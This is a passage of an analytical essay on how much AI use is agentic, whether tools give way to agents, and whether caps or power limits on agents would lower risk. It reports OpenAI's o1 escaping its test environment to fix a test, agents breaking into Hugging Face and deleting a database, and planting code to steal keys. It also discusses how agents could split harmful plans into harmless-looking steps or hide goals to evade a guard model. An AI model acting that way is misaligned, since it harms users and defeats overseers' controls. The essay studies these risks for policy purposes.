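| Hours worked | Anthropic, August 2026 | 86% by agents | Wilmers and colleagues | One very unusual company |
| Research work | Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% led by Claude | Mint | AI rated the work |

Much of the spread comes from the length of agents' jobs. On OpenRouter, agents used 5.2 times as many tokens as humans. If an agent's job takes k times as many tokens as a human conversation, there are 5.2/k agent jobs for every conversation, and agents' share of requests is

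(5.2/k) / (1 + 5.2/k).

With the token ratios from the earlier section on denominators, agents' share of requests is 57% if k is 4, 26% if k is 15, and 0.4% if k is 1,200. Agents could therefore use 84% of tokens while handling most requests or hardly any. OpenRouter's agents do a lot of programming, which suggests a high ratio and a low share of requests, but nobody has published the average ratio.

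The user populations also differ. OpenRouter serves developers, who adopted agents early, while the big chat assistants serve the general public. A world average that counted each person equally would be much closer to the chat assistants' figures. Data from late 2025 also predate a 14-fold increase in agent tokens on OpenRouter.

These data provide rough inputs for the risk calculations in the earlier sections. Agents probably handle a small minority of all requests, most tokens on developers' platforms and a large part of the work at a few technology companies. No dataset in the table measures the share of consequential decisions that agents handle, which would be the most useful share for estimating ordinary mistakes.

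### How many agents hold high-stakes powers

Agents appear to take irreversible actions only rarely, but we can't infer from this how many of them could. Suppose 1,000 agents make equal numbers of tool calls. If all 1,000 can make payments and each makes one in every 125 calls, 0.8% of the calls are payments. If only eight can make payments, and every call they make is a payment, the share is the same. A hijacker could steal money through any of the 1,000 agents in the first case, but through only eight in the second.

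Stein's data are closer to a count of what agents can do. The number of public MCP servers with payment functions rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, when they made up about 8% of the collection. This was a 34-fold increase, but the number of agent tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have spread about as fast as agent tools overall.

Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Finance is the main exception, with many more action tools than Stein's overall pattern would predict for high-stakes work. In other high-stakes occupations, the tools tend to handle the less dangerous tasks. Medical tools, for instance, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

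Counts of specialised tools leave out what agents can do with general-purpose ones. An agent that controls a browser can make a payment without a payment tool if its user is logged in to a bank. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's study, and 94% of those downloads involved the ability to act. What an agent can do with such tools depends on its user's accounts and passwords, which do not appear in any public record. Probably many more agents could move money than have a payment tool.

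Anthropic's data have a different gap, which concerns the riskiest uses. The tool calls that Claude rated as riskiest included planting hidden code to steal access keys, though Anthropic believes many of these calls were security tests. Other agents traded cryptocurrency with little supervision, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. To protect privacy, its system also discards any group of actions that comes from too few customers, so a dangerous use adopted by only two or three companies would be missing from the results, although it might matter more than all the code editing.

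Reversible actions can also have serious consequences. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, in more than half of which people delegated consequential tasks. The sample mixed chatbot conversations with coding-agent sessions, so the result does not show how many of these tasks went to agents.

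Even a very low rate of irreversible actions can produce a large number of them. If the 0.8% rate from Anthropic's customers applied to the billion decisions its internal agents made in August, about 8 million would have been irreversible. The internal rate could be quite different, and most irreversible actions are as harmless as sending an email. To find the dangerous ones, a regulator would need records from the systems agents act on. Stein's project, part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, points to the share of all transactions that agents carry out as one such measure for finance.

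## Whether agents displace tools, and whether restricting them would lower risk

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be tool-like by default. If he was right, the agentic share would stay low without rules. The independent researcher Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will displace tools, because users get more value from agents and because acting helps a system learn. If Gwern is right, keeping the agentic share low will require restricting agents. Whether a restriction would lower risk depends on which agents it affects and what people use instead.

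### The economic argument

Gwern's economic argument has four steps.

1. People want results more than advice. A driver asks for directions in order to get somewhere, and would rather arrive without driving.
2. A person who has to approve or carry out each action slows the whole process down.
3. As AI improves, the person catches fewer of its errors and eventually adds more errors than they catch.
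4. Users who remove the person therefore outcompete users who don't.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the delay. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a job takes, and the software becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

times faster. However large k gets, this stays below 1/h. In Gwern's example, a person who accounts for half the delay in a trading system keeps it from ever running more than twice as fast. That would cripple a firm that trades in microseconds, but it would hardly matter to a company with 30 days to pay an invoice. For that company, the clerk's wages are a better reason to use an agent.

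Gwern supports the claim about errors mainly with chess contests in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong move, decided more and more games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. But the rules of chess define exactly what counts as winning, whereas a clerk may know things about a supplier that appear in no record. In jobs like the clerk's, people will probably remain useful checkers for much longer, unless relying on the software makes them worse at checking.

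Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. Carlsmith's premise about incentives relies on similar reasoning. Agent use has grown quickly since Gwern wrote, as one would expect from Gwern's argument.

### The argument from intelligence

Gwern also argues that the best tool can't be more intelligent than the best agent. An agent can always choose to only answer, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. As Gwern notes, this assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent that deletes a live database evidently hasn't, so the argument is weak evidence that a company should prefer the agents it can buy now.

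Gwern argues that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within one part in 1,000 of the possible range. If it receives results for random doses, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them. If it can choose each dose, it can halve the remaining range every time, so ten results are enough. Gwern cites a theoretical reduction of this size, from about 1/ε examples to about log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. AlphaGo is another example. It first learned to play Go by predicting human players' moves, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

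These examples mostly concern how developers train a model, which is separate from how people deploy it. AlphaGo trained by playing against itself, but it could still have served as a tool that recommends moves to a human player. Letting a model choose which examples to study is also very different from letting it send money. So even if Gwern is right that the most intelligent systems will learn by acting, people could use them just to answer questions, and the agentic share of deployments could stay low.

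Training may still affect how safe the tools are. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training for effectiveness makes AI systems more driven, whatever their developers intend. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A chatbot built on such a model would be a tool-like deployment but might lack the harmless motives that Karnofsky expected of a tool.

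### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong thinks a tool could recommend being turned into an agent even if it has no desires. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control, the plan will use them as effectively as possible. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the person has. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it.

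This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan could be a complicated scheme that has the conversion as a side effect, or it could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its recommendations. In the second case, nobody would have given the tool any new powers, so a count of agentic deployments would miss the change.

A commenter objected that a tool told to do a task and stop would not create an agent, since the agent would not stop. Armstrong replied that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, even if the plan creates an agent that keeps going. The commenter was unconvinced, pointing out that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells.

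The comparison with Google Maps works only for narrow tools, because a general planner might be able to represent itself as a resource, which a route planner cannot do. Armstrong acknowledged that the argument clearly works in a toy example and that the main question is how far it generalises. The argument also requires the owner to accept the plan. Companies already sell agents and advertise them heavily, so a chatbot that recommended using one would add little to the pressure Gwern describes. The argument matters more for a society that has banned agents and relies on very capable planners, because those planners might keep producing plans that undermine the ban.

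### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) rejects the idea that competition leads to general-purpose agents with goals of their own. He argues that people value AI for the services it provides, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. No single service needs every ability, so developers can build a separate system for each task. If one service develops new ones, the collection can become as general as any single agent.

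Each service Drexler describes would have a limited task and limited resources. Developers could test its components separately and have independent systems criticise its proposals. Drexler also argues that stronger optimisation makes a system stick more closely to its task, because time spent on anything else, such as planning to take over the world, is wasted.

This answers Gwern only in part, because many of Drexler's services are agents. A self-driving car acts without asking its passenger, but its job is to complete a trip. Drexler expects people to hand over decisions that must be made very quickly, such as launching a defensive missile, but to keep control of strategy. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader usually has time to choose among them. Even plans for a very fast response, such as a nuclear counterstrike, take years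 to prepare.

In a world like this, agents could account for a very large share of requests or actions but a small share of strategic decisions. Much of the risk would depend on whether people really kept control of strategy. The pace of the strikes on Iran suggests that even when commanders make the final decision, they may have little time to examine each option.

Drexler did not foresee how general the underlying models would become. His report left the impression that each task would get its own model, trained from scratch. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, objects that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. A problem with a shared foundation model can affect all the services built on it at once, which makes them less useful as independent critics of one another.

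Drexler also concedes that no clear line separates safe services from dangerous agents. A system that can develop any service can develop a dangerous agent, and Drexler thinks people probably will build general agents unless somebody prevents it. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which Drexler says such agents could emerge "with relative ease". Drexler hopes that by then people will have equally capable services to help contain them.

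### Unreliability, liability and distrust

Gwern's pressure affects some jobs more than others, because removing the reviewer saves money but lets more errors through. Let w be the cost of having a person check a job, q the probability that the check would have stopped a harmful error, and L the average loss from such an error. A company that minimises its expected costs will remove the check only if

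w > q × L.

Suppose a company pays a reviewer $2 to check each job an agent does, and the check would stop an error in one job in 1,000. The company should let the agent work unchecked when an error would cost less than $2,000, and keep the reviewer when it would cost more. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable, the cut-off rises to $20,000. These figures are invented, but they suggest that agents will displace tools in low-stakes work first and move into higher-stakes work as they improve. Agents' share of requests would then rise sooner than their share of the money at stake.

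The rule counts only losses that the company pays for. If its customers bear half the cost of each error, the cut-off doubles and the company uses unchecked agents for jobs that are too risky for society as a whole. Liability law can correct this by making the company pay the full cost, but it is less effective when a loss exceeds what the company can pay.

Distrust matters because nobody knows q in advance. A cautious manager will assume it is high and keep the reviewer longer than necessary, which may be one cause of the deployment overhang described earlier. But experience can also make a manager's estimate too low. If q is one in 1,000, a manager who watches 500 jobs has a 61% chance of seeing no harmful errors. These costs slow the displacement of tools, but they are unlikely to stop it in jobs where agents keep getting more reliable.

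### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much an economy might gain by using agents. It compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, AI agents can replace workers and researchers completely, and companies can create more agents by buying computing hardware.

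In Tool World, output Y is

Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α),

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and α is 0.35. In Agent World it is

Y = K^α × [A × (H + ωG)]^(1 − α),

where G is the number of agents and ω is the number of workers that each agent can replace, between 1 and 10. Once agents do nearly all the work, doubling their number raises output by about 57% even if capital and technology stay the same. A human workforce grows by well under 1% a year, so Tool World has no comparable way to expand.

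Research increases A. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10–90% more productive, while in Agent World each agent can do the work of up to 20 researchers. In both worlds, new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. Annual growth averaged 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, a mean gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was 2.6 points. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A few simulations with explosive growth raise that average. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times as large.

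Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2% of the simulations, by roughly 0.1 points a year. In these, agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. If Gwern's proof applied to whole economies, this could not happen, since an economy with agents could always use them as tools. It probably happens here because the equation for research in Agent World leaves out the boost that AI tools give to human researchers, whereas a real economy could use both agents and tools.

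Agents made a dramatic difference to growth only when they dominated research. When they were less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth improved only slightly. When they were 90% or more, the report variously puts the growth advantage by 2045 at over 15, at least 25 and over 30 percentage points a year. It attributes this pattern to the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which it says only a huge number of agents can outweigh.

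This finding does not show the effect of raising the agentic share from, say, 50% to 90%, because the share is an outcome of each simulation. The simulations that reach 90% also tend to have cheap computing and very capable agents, which would raise growth anyway. Sytsma did not simulate a law that kept the share below 90% in an economy that could otherwise have reached it.

The most important assumption for risk is that the agents are safe. In Agent World, nobody loses control of an agent, and no mass unemployment or political backlash interrupts growth. Sytsma therefore estimates how much Tool World's extra safety would have to be worth to make up for its slower growth. The estimate is 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes uncertainty, or 2.4 to 7.7 times if the growth gap continues after 2045.

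These amounts are small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. Someone who values avoiding a catastrophe at 100 times annual GDP should, on the figures up to 2045, prefer Tool World if agents would raise the probability of one by more than about 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Carlsmith's estimate of over 10% would easily justify Tool World if using only tools removed most of that risk. But companies and governments would be reluctant to give up agents, because in the median case of the same simulations, making self-replicating agents possible one year sooner was worth about 60% of annual GDP.

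### Scientist AI

Restricting agents would mean giving up less if tools could do more of what people want from agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a very capable predictor called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only through its answers.

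It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories about what causes what and weigh them by how well they explain the data. An inference machine would use these theories to estimate the probability that an answer Y to a question X is true. If several theories fit the data, it would average over them instead of relying on one.

A chatbot can choose among many acceptable answers, and its training rewards the ones people like. For Scientist AI, each well-posed question has one correct probability given the data and the starting assumptions, so an ideally trained system could not slant its answer. It would also keep no memory between questions. LawZero, the organisation Bengio set up to build the system, describes it in *The Case for Scientist AI* as a predictor that is never trained to act in the world.

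A prediction can still change what it predicts. If a trusted system forecasts that a candidate will lose, some supporters may stay at home. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, so that it has no reason to consider its own influence. People who read the forecast may still change their votes, however. A second copy of the system could assess whether releasing the answer would do harm.

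Scientists could use the predictor without handing their work to an agent. It would suggest experiments likely to distinguish between competing theories. This would capture some of the gain Gwern attributes to choosing what to learn from, but people would still run the experiments, so the delay would remain.

The predictor could also guard agents. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action breaks a safety rule under any of the rule's plausible meanings. If the probability exceeded a threshold, software would block the action. In the invoice example, the predictor might estimate a 15% chance that the message with new account details was fraudulent, which would be enough to block the payment.

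A threshold for single actions may be too weak for long jobs. If a guard allows any action with less than a 0.1% chance of harm, a job with 200 independent actions could have up to an 18% chance of including a harmful one. An agent could also divide a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless. The guard would therefore have to assess whole plans as well as single actions. Bengio and colleagues add that the guard must be at least as capable as the agent, and they are not certain that a guard would be enough if the agent hid its goals.

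The 2025 paper is a research plan, so the main doubt is whether anyone can build the system it proposes. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in practice and in theory, and that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as agents. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, which leaves room for error and perhaps for hidden goals. In a later safety case, LawZero argues that the predictor would not develop such goals, but says that the case depends on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes.

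### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. A programmer would only need to write a short loop around it.

1. List some possible next actions, and ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve the goal.
2. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
3. Add the result to the next question, and start again.

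A loop that queries a predictor about each of 20 possible actions at every step would make 1,000 queries over a 50-step job. The loop would supply the memory and goals that the predictor lacks. This is essentially how developers turn language models into agents today, so a rule about what kind of model companies may build cannot set the share of deployments that are agentic.

The resulting agent could be safer than one whose training gave it goals of its own, because its user would have chosen the goal and could read it. But the user might be malicious, and Bengio and colleagues warn that asking for plans could bring back the danger of instrumental goals. If the most effective plan requires gaining power, a predictor that accurately identifies the best plan will recommend doing so. They propose using another copy of the predictor as a guard, along with security measures and laws, but anyone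 with their own copy of the software could remove the guard.

Bengio himself now plans to build agents this way. When interviewer Robert Wiblin pointed out that the world is demanding agents, Bengio replied that the predictor would first improve monitoring of existing agents and then become the basis for a safer one. This plan is a sensible response to demand, but it makes Scientist AI less of an alternative to agents than its name suggests.

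Because tools are easy to turn into agents, holding agents back temporarily also carries a risk. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that if tools keep improving in the meantime, the first serious agents will be able to consult excellent planners. People would then miss the period when agents are too weak to do much damage and their failures can serve as warnings. The essay suggests speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools.

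This argument has lost some of its force because agents have been in wide use for some time and have produced warnings. It would regain that force if a government banned agents for several years and then lifted the ban. The outcome would depend on what people did during the ban. If they used better tools to fix security flaws and build guards, as Drexler hopes, the later agents might be less dangerous despite being more capable.

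### Limits on numbers and limits on powers

A government could cap the number of agents or limit what each agent can do. Bengio and colleagues mention limiting an agent by training it only in a narrow field, restricting its actions, or letting it plan only a short way ahead.

The coding and payment agents described earlier show how differently these rules can work. The coding agent's expected harm was $0.20 a year, and the payment agent's was $60. Suppose there are 90,000 coding agents and 10,000 payment agents, and we count only the harm that agents do.

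| Rule | Agents left | Expected harm per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | $618,000 | |
| Cap of 50,000, with agents removed at random | 50,000 | $309,000 | 50% |
| Cap of 50,000, with every payment agent kept | 50,000 | $608,000 | 2% |
| Payment agents can reach $100,000 instead of $2 million | 100,000 | $48,000 | 92% |
| A person approves each payment and stops 90% of the bad ones | 100,000 | $78,000 | 87% |

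A real cap might work more like the third row than the second. Companies would give up their least valuable agents first, and an agent that can move money is probably more valuable than one that edits test files. In that case, the cap would halve the number of agents but leave nearly all the harm in place.

A cap on the number of agents works better when the danger grows with that number. It could keep a connected population below the contagion threshold, or keep the volume of work within what reviewers can check. It could also slow the gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines. But a cap would do little about an agent powerful enough to cause a catastrophe alone, since any cap above zero would still allow one such agent.

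Anyone enforcing a cap must also decide what counts as an agent. If the rule counted only systems that act without approval, a company could comply by having employees approve every action without checking it, which would lower the official agentic share but hardly reduce the risk. A limit on powers can avoid this problem. For example, a bank could require a second approval for every large payment, whether the request came from an agent, a clerk, or a clerk copying a chatbot's answer.

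Limits on what agents can do have loopholes too. Removing an agent's payment tool may achieve little if the agent can still pay through a web browser. A user can get around a 50-step limit by starting a new job every 50 steps and giving it notes from the last one. The limits also make agents less profitable, so companies would press governments to relax them.

### Where the restricted work would go

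If a rule covers only some providers, customers may move to others. Suppose a fraction m of the restricted agents' work moves to unrestricted agents, which are r times as hazardous, and people do the rest with tools. If tools are b times as hazardous as the restricted agents were, the new risk as a multiple of the old is

m × r + (1 − m) × b.

In the earlier example, tools caused a tenth as many incidents as agents, so b is 0.1. Suppose the unrestricted agents are three times as hazardous as the ones they replace, perhaps because nobody monitors them. The risk falls by 61% if 10% of the work moves to them, but rises by 55% if half of it does. The restriction raises risk once more than about 31% of the work moves. Nobody has measured m or r for agents, so these figures show only that even moderate displacement can cancel the benefit.

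If agents are restricted, how much of their use moves elsewhere will depend on the kind of work. A programmer can switch to a foreign provider in minutes, or download an open model and run an agent at home, but a company cannot easily move its payments away from the banks its suppliers use. Rules that apply where an action takes effect, such as at a bank, a hospital or a laboratory that makes DNA, should therefore be harder to avoid by moving elsewhere than rules for AI providers. They would also cover agents built on open models, which no provider can switch off.

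A cap on commercial deployments would also not cover the agents that AI companies run internally, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. A strict cap could lead the companies to run more agents internally, where they are harder for outsiders to see.

Displacement between countries is harder to prevent. Sytsma's model contains a single economy, so it cannot show whether a country that kept to tools would lose business to one that used agents, or would benefit from importing what the agents made. If the growth gap in the model is even roughly right, a government that restricted agents when others did not would face great pressure to lift the restrictions. Bengio, in an interview with Fortune (2026), called the pressure to automate work "irresistible".

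Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only way out of this competition, and hope safe, useful predictors would make agreement easier because each country would give up less. RAND's Tool World may overstate what countries would give up, since it includes only narrow tools that raise a researcher's output by at most 90%. A predictor that could do most of a scientist's thinking might raise that output by far more, though people would still have to carry out the experiments.

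## How the future share is forecast, and how the forecasts are disputed

A government deciding whether to restrict agents would want to know how common they are likely to become without a restriction. People have tried to forecast this by reasoning from incentives, extending usage trends, asking companies about their plans, and relying on the judgement of analysts and forecasters. Most of their forecasts are of something related, such as the percentage of companies that will have at least one agent, rather than the agentic share itself. That percentage could reach 100% while people still sent nearly all their requests to chatbots.

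### Arguing from incentives

Karnofsky expected in 2012 that advanced AI would be tool-like by default, and Gwern later predicted the opposite. Both reasoned from what developers and users would find worthwhile, without any usage data.

This method works even before a technology exists. It assumes that the forecaster has found the strongest incentive and that no law or disaster will override it. Its main weakness is that it gives a direction without a date or a number. Neither Karnofsky nor Gwern named a share or a year, so nobody can score their forecasts the way weather forecasts are scored.

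In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, an online discussion held 11 years after Karnofsky's forecast, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern was winning, because developers were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. The data described earlier allow a more detailed verdict, but it depends on which total the agentic share is measured against.

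| What we count | Where things stand in 2026 | Better forecast so far |
|---|---|---|
| People | Far more use chat assistants than agents | Karnofsky's |
| Requests | Agents probably handle a small minority | Karnofsky's |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 84% agentic, leaving out mixed traffic | Gwern's |
| Hours worked at Anthropic | Agents work 86% of them | Gwern's |
| Research work at Anthropic | Claude leads 26% | Karnofsky's, but the share is rising fast |

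Gwern's forecast matches the trends in use better than the levels, since agents' use of tokens on OpenRouter grew five times as much as people's between February and August 2026. Karnofsky's forecast can't strictly be tested yet, because it was about machines vastly more intelligent than people. A defender of Karnofsky could add that language models became so general mostly by learning to predict text, and that developers added the loop and the action tools afterwards. A defender of Gwern could reply that much of the recent improvement came from rewarding models for results, as Gwern's argument about learning would suggest.

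Even a correct forecast of the share could have misjudged the risk. Another commenter in the same discussion recalled a standard example of a dangerous agent, a robot that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room to make sure it is full. The commenter expected a robot running on a language model to use common sense, fill the cauldron and stop if asked. So someone who in 2012 correctly predicted the number of agents might still have greatly overestimated the damage each would do by taking instructions too literally. The commenter still thought that power-seeking and deception were valid concerns. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can cause serious trouble without misunderstanding plain English.

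### Extending a trend

Data on usage over time give a forecaster numbers to extrapolate, which an argument from incentives does not. To extrapolate them, the forecaster has to choose a curve and assume that whatever drove the past change will continue.

Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads shows how much the curve matters. The figure was under 1% in February 2026, which we can treat as 1%, and 26% in August. A straight line adds another 25 percentage points every six months. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off below a ceiling. If s is the share and c is the ceiling, an S-curve of the usual (logistic) kind multiplies the ratio

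s / (c − s)

by the same factor in every period. With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio rose from 1/99 to 26/74, or about 35-fold. Another 35-fold rise would bring it to about 12.2, and the share to 12.2/13.2, or 92%.

| Date | Straight line | S-curve, ceiling of 100% | S-curve, ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 (estimated by Anthropic) | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| November 2026 | 39% | 67% | 44% |
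| February 2027 | 51% | 92% | 49% |
| August 2027 | 76% | 99.8% | 50% |
| February 2028 | 101% | 100% | 50% |

The straight line and the steeper S-curve differ by 41 points after six months, and the line reaches an impossible 101% a year after that. All three curves pass through both of Anthropic's figures, so those figures can't be used to choose between them. A ceiling of 50% would make sense if half the work required something that agents do badly, or if the company insisted that people lead it. A November figure near 67% would be good evidence for the steeper S-curve. A figure near 40% would rule out the steeper S-curve, but would hardly distinguish the straight line from the lower S-curve.

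The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has extended the same series and several others. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, defined roughly as the point at which a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The agentic share of that company's research work could then be close to 100%.

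Their methods gave different dates. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gave late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. A straight-line projection of "research taste", roughly the skill of deciding what to try, gave July or September 2027. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched the current pace of progress, and a later date when they also required the histories to match the pace in May. After weighing these results, every member of the team expects the milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development.

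AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot within a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little further change. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November had been less than 4%. The group was right to revise its forecast when the evidence changed, but a date that can move by more than a year in three months needs a wide margin of error.

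Critics doubt both the evidence and the method. METR's report relies on data that outsiders mostly cannot see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that many forecasts extend scores on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a program can grade. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, agents could handle only much shorter tasks in real work, and at OpenAI the gap between forecast and reality widened from June to October 2026. If Naam is right, a trend in benchmark scores will overstate how soon companies can hand whole jobs to agents. The objection applies less to Anthropic's series, which describes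 real work, although Anthropic's own models rated it.

### Asking companies what they plan

Surveys can detect decisions that have not yet affected usage. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders at large organisations in late 2025. According to Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work*, nearly three quarters of the companies planned to deploy agentic AI within two years. Fewer were already using it, and only about a fifth reported an established system for governing autonomous agents.

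Using this as a forecast assumes that plans survive budgets and security reviews, and that the respondents meant the same thing by "agentic". The survey gives some reason to doubt that plans survive. A quarter of the organisations had moved a significant share of their AI experiments into regular use, but more than half expected to reach that point within several months, and projects often take longer than the people in charge of them expect.

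Deloitte's two-year period ends in late 2027, so nobody can compare the plans with what happened yet. The McKinsey survey mentioned earlier gives a rough idea of the pace. If the proportion of respondents scaling up agents rose by another 13 points in a year, it would reach 53%. That is well short of three quarters, but a company can deploy an agent without scaling it up, so both surveys could prove accurate.

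Plans can also change if agents disappoint. In October 2025, a survey of marketing-technology leaders by Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, found that 81% were testing agents or had already introduced them. Of those with agents in pilots or regular use, 45% said vendors' agents had not performed as promised. Yet 89% of the leaders who were testing or introducing agents expected significant benefits, so the disappointment had apparently not deterred many of them. The products they judged are also now more than a year old.

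Even if the companies carry out their plans, we would learn little about the agentic share, because a company would count as having deployed agents whether that share was low or high. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey of workers by the accounting firm PwC, in which 14% used generative AI every day and 6% used agents. If every agent user was also a daily user of generative AI, the agentic share was 6% of workers but 43% of daily users.

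### Gartner's forecasts

Analysts can consider things that trends and surveys miss, such as a change in what vendors are selling. Their forecasts depend on their judgement being sound, which outsiders often cannot check. Gartner, for example, has published several widely quoted forecasts about agents without showing how it arrived at the numbers.

The forecasts in the table come from two Gartner press releases. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) warned that most agent projects were early experiments driven by hype. In August, Gartner (2025) told software executives that they had three to six months to set their agent strategy or risk falling behind.

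| Forecast | Published | Due | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of enterprise applications include task-specific agents | August 2025 | End of 2026 | Products |
| More than 40% of agent projects cancelled | June 2025 | End of 2027 | Projects |
| 33% of enterprise applications include agentic AI | June 2025 | 2028 | Products |
| At least 15% of day-to-day work decisions made autonomously by agents | June 2025 | 2028 | Decisions |

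In June, Gartner expected a third of applications to include "agentic AI" by 2028. Two months later, it expected 40% to include "task-specific agents" by the end of 2026. Both forecasts can be right only if "task-specific agents" is a much broader category than "agentic AI".

The 40% forecast is for December 31, 2026, but its wording makes it hard to score. The headline has "40%", while the text has "up to 40%", so a result of 10% would contradict the headline but fit the text. Scoring the headline also requires a list of enterprise applications and a way to tell whether each one really contains an agent.

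The share of applications with agents is hard to measure because vendors relabel ordinary products. Gartner uses the term "agent washing" for selling chatbots, assistants and older office automation as agents. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were genuine, which is at most 6.5% if "thousands" means at least 2,000. If 40% of applications advertised an agent and only 6.5% of those agents were genuine, the true share would be 2.6%. The actual share is probably much higher than that, because big vendors supply many of the applications and are more likely to have working agents. But a survey that relies on product names could still be badly wrong.

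Relabelling also distorts estimates of risk. The invented hazard rates used earlier were one incident a year per 10,000 agents and one per 100,000 tools. At those rates, a regulator that counts 400,000 agents from product names will expect 40 incidents a year. If half of them are actually tools relabelled as agents, the expected number is 22. A regulator can also underestimate the risk, because a chatbot can gain the ability to act without changing its name.

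A high cancellation rate would not necessarily reduce the agentic share. If companies start 100 equal projects and cancel 40, the remaining 60 need to grow by only two thirds to do as much work as the original 100. The cancellations could also make the average agent safer. Gartner expects companies to cancel projects because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls, and cancellations for the last reason would remove agents that their owners cannot control.

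The forecast about decisions is the most relevant to ordinary mistakes, but it also counts decisions that people make without AI, so it is not quite an agentic share. If agents made 15% of all work decisions in 2028 and AI of some kind influenced 60%, the agentic share of AI-influenced decisions would be 25%. Gartner also doesn't define a day-to-day work decision, so an agent that sorts a thousand emails could count as making a thousand decisions or none.

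Gartner has a commercial interest in these forecasts because it sells research and advice to the companies that have to act on them. Both releases advertise its reports and conferences. This interest favours striking numbers with close deadlines, but not necessarily higher ones, because a warning about failed projects can sell advice as well as a warning about falling behind. Deloitte, which advises companies on adopting AI, has a similar interest in the subject of its survey.

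### Which way forecasters have erred

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

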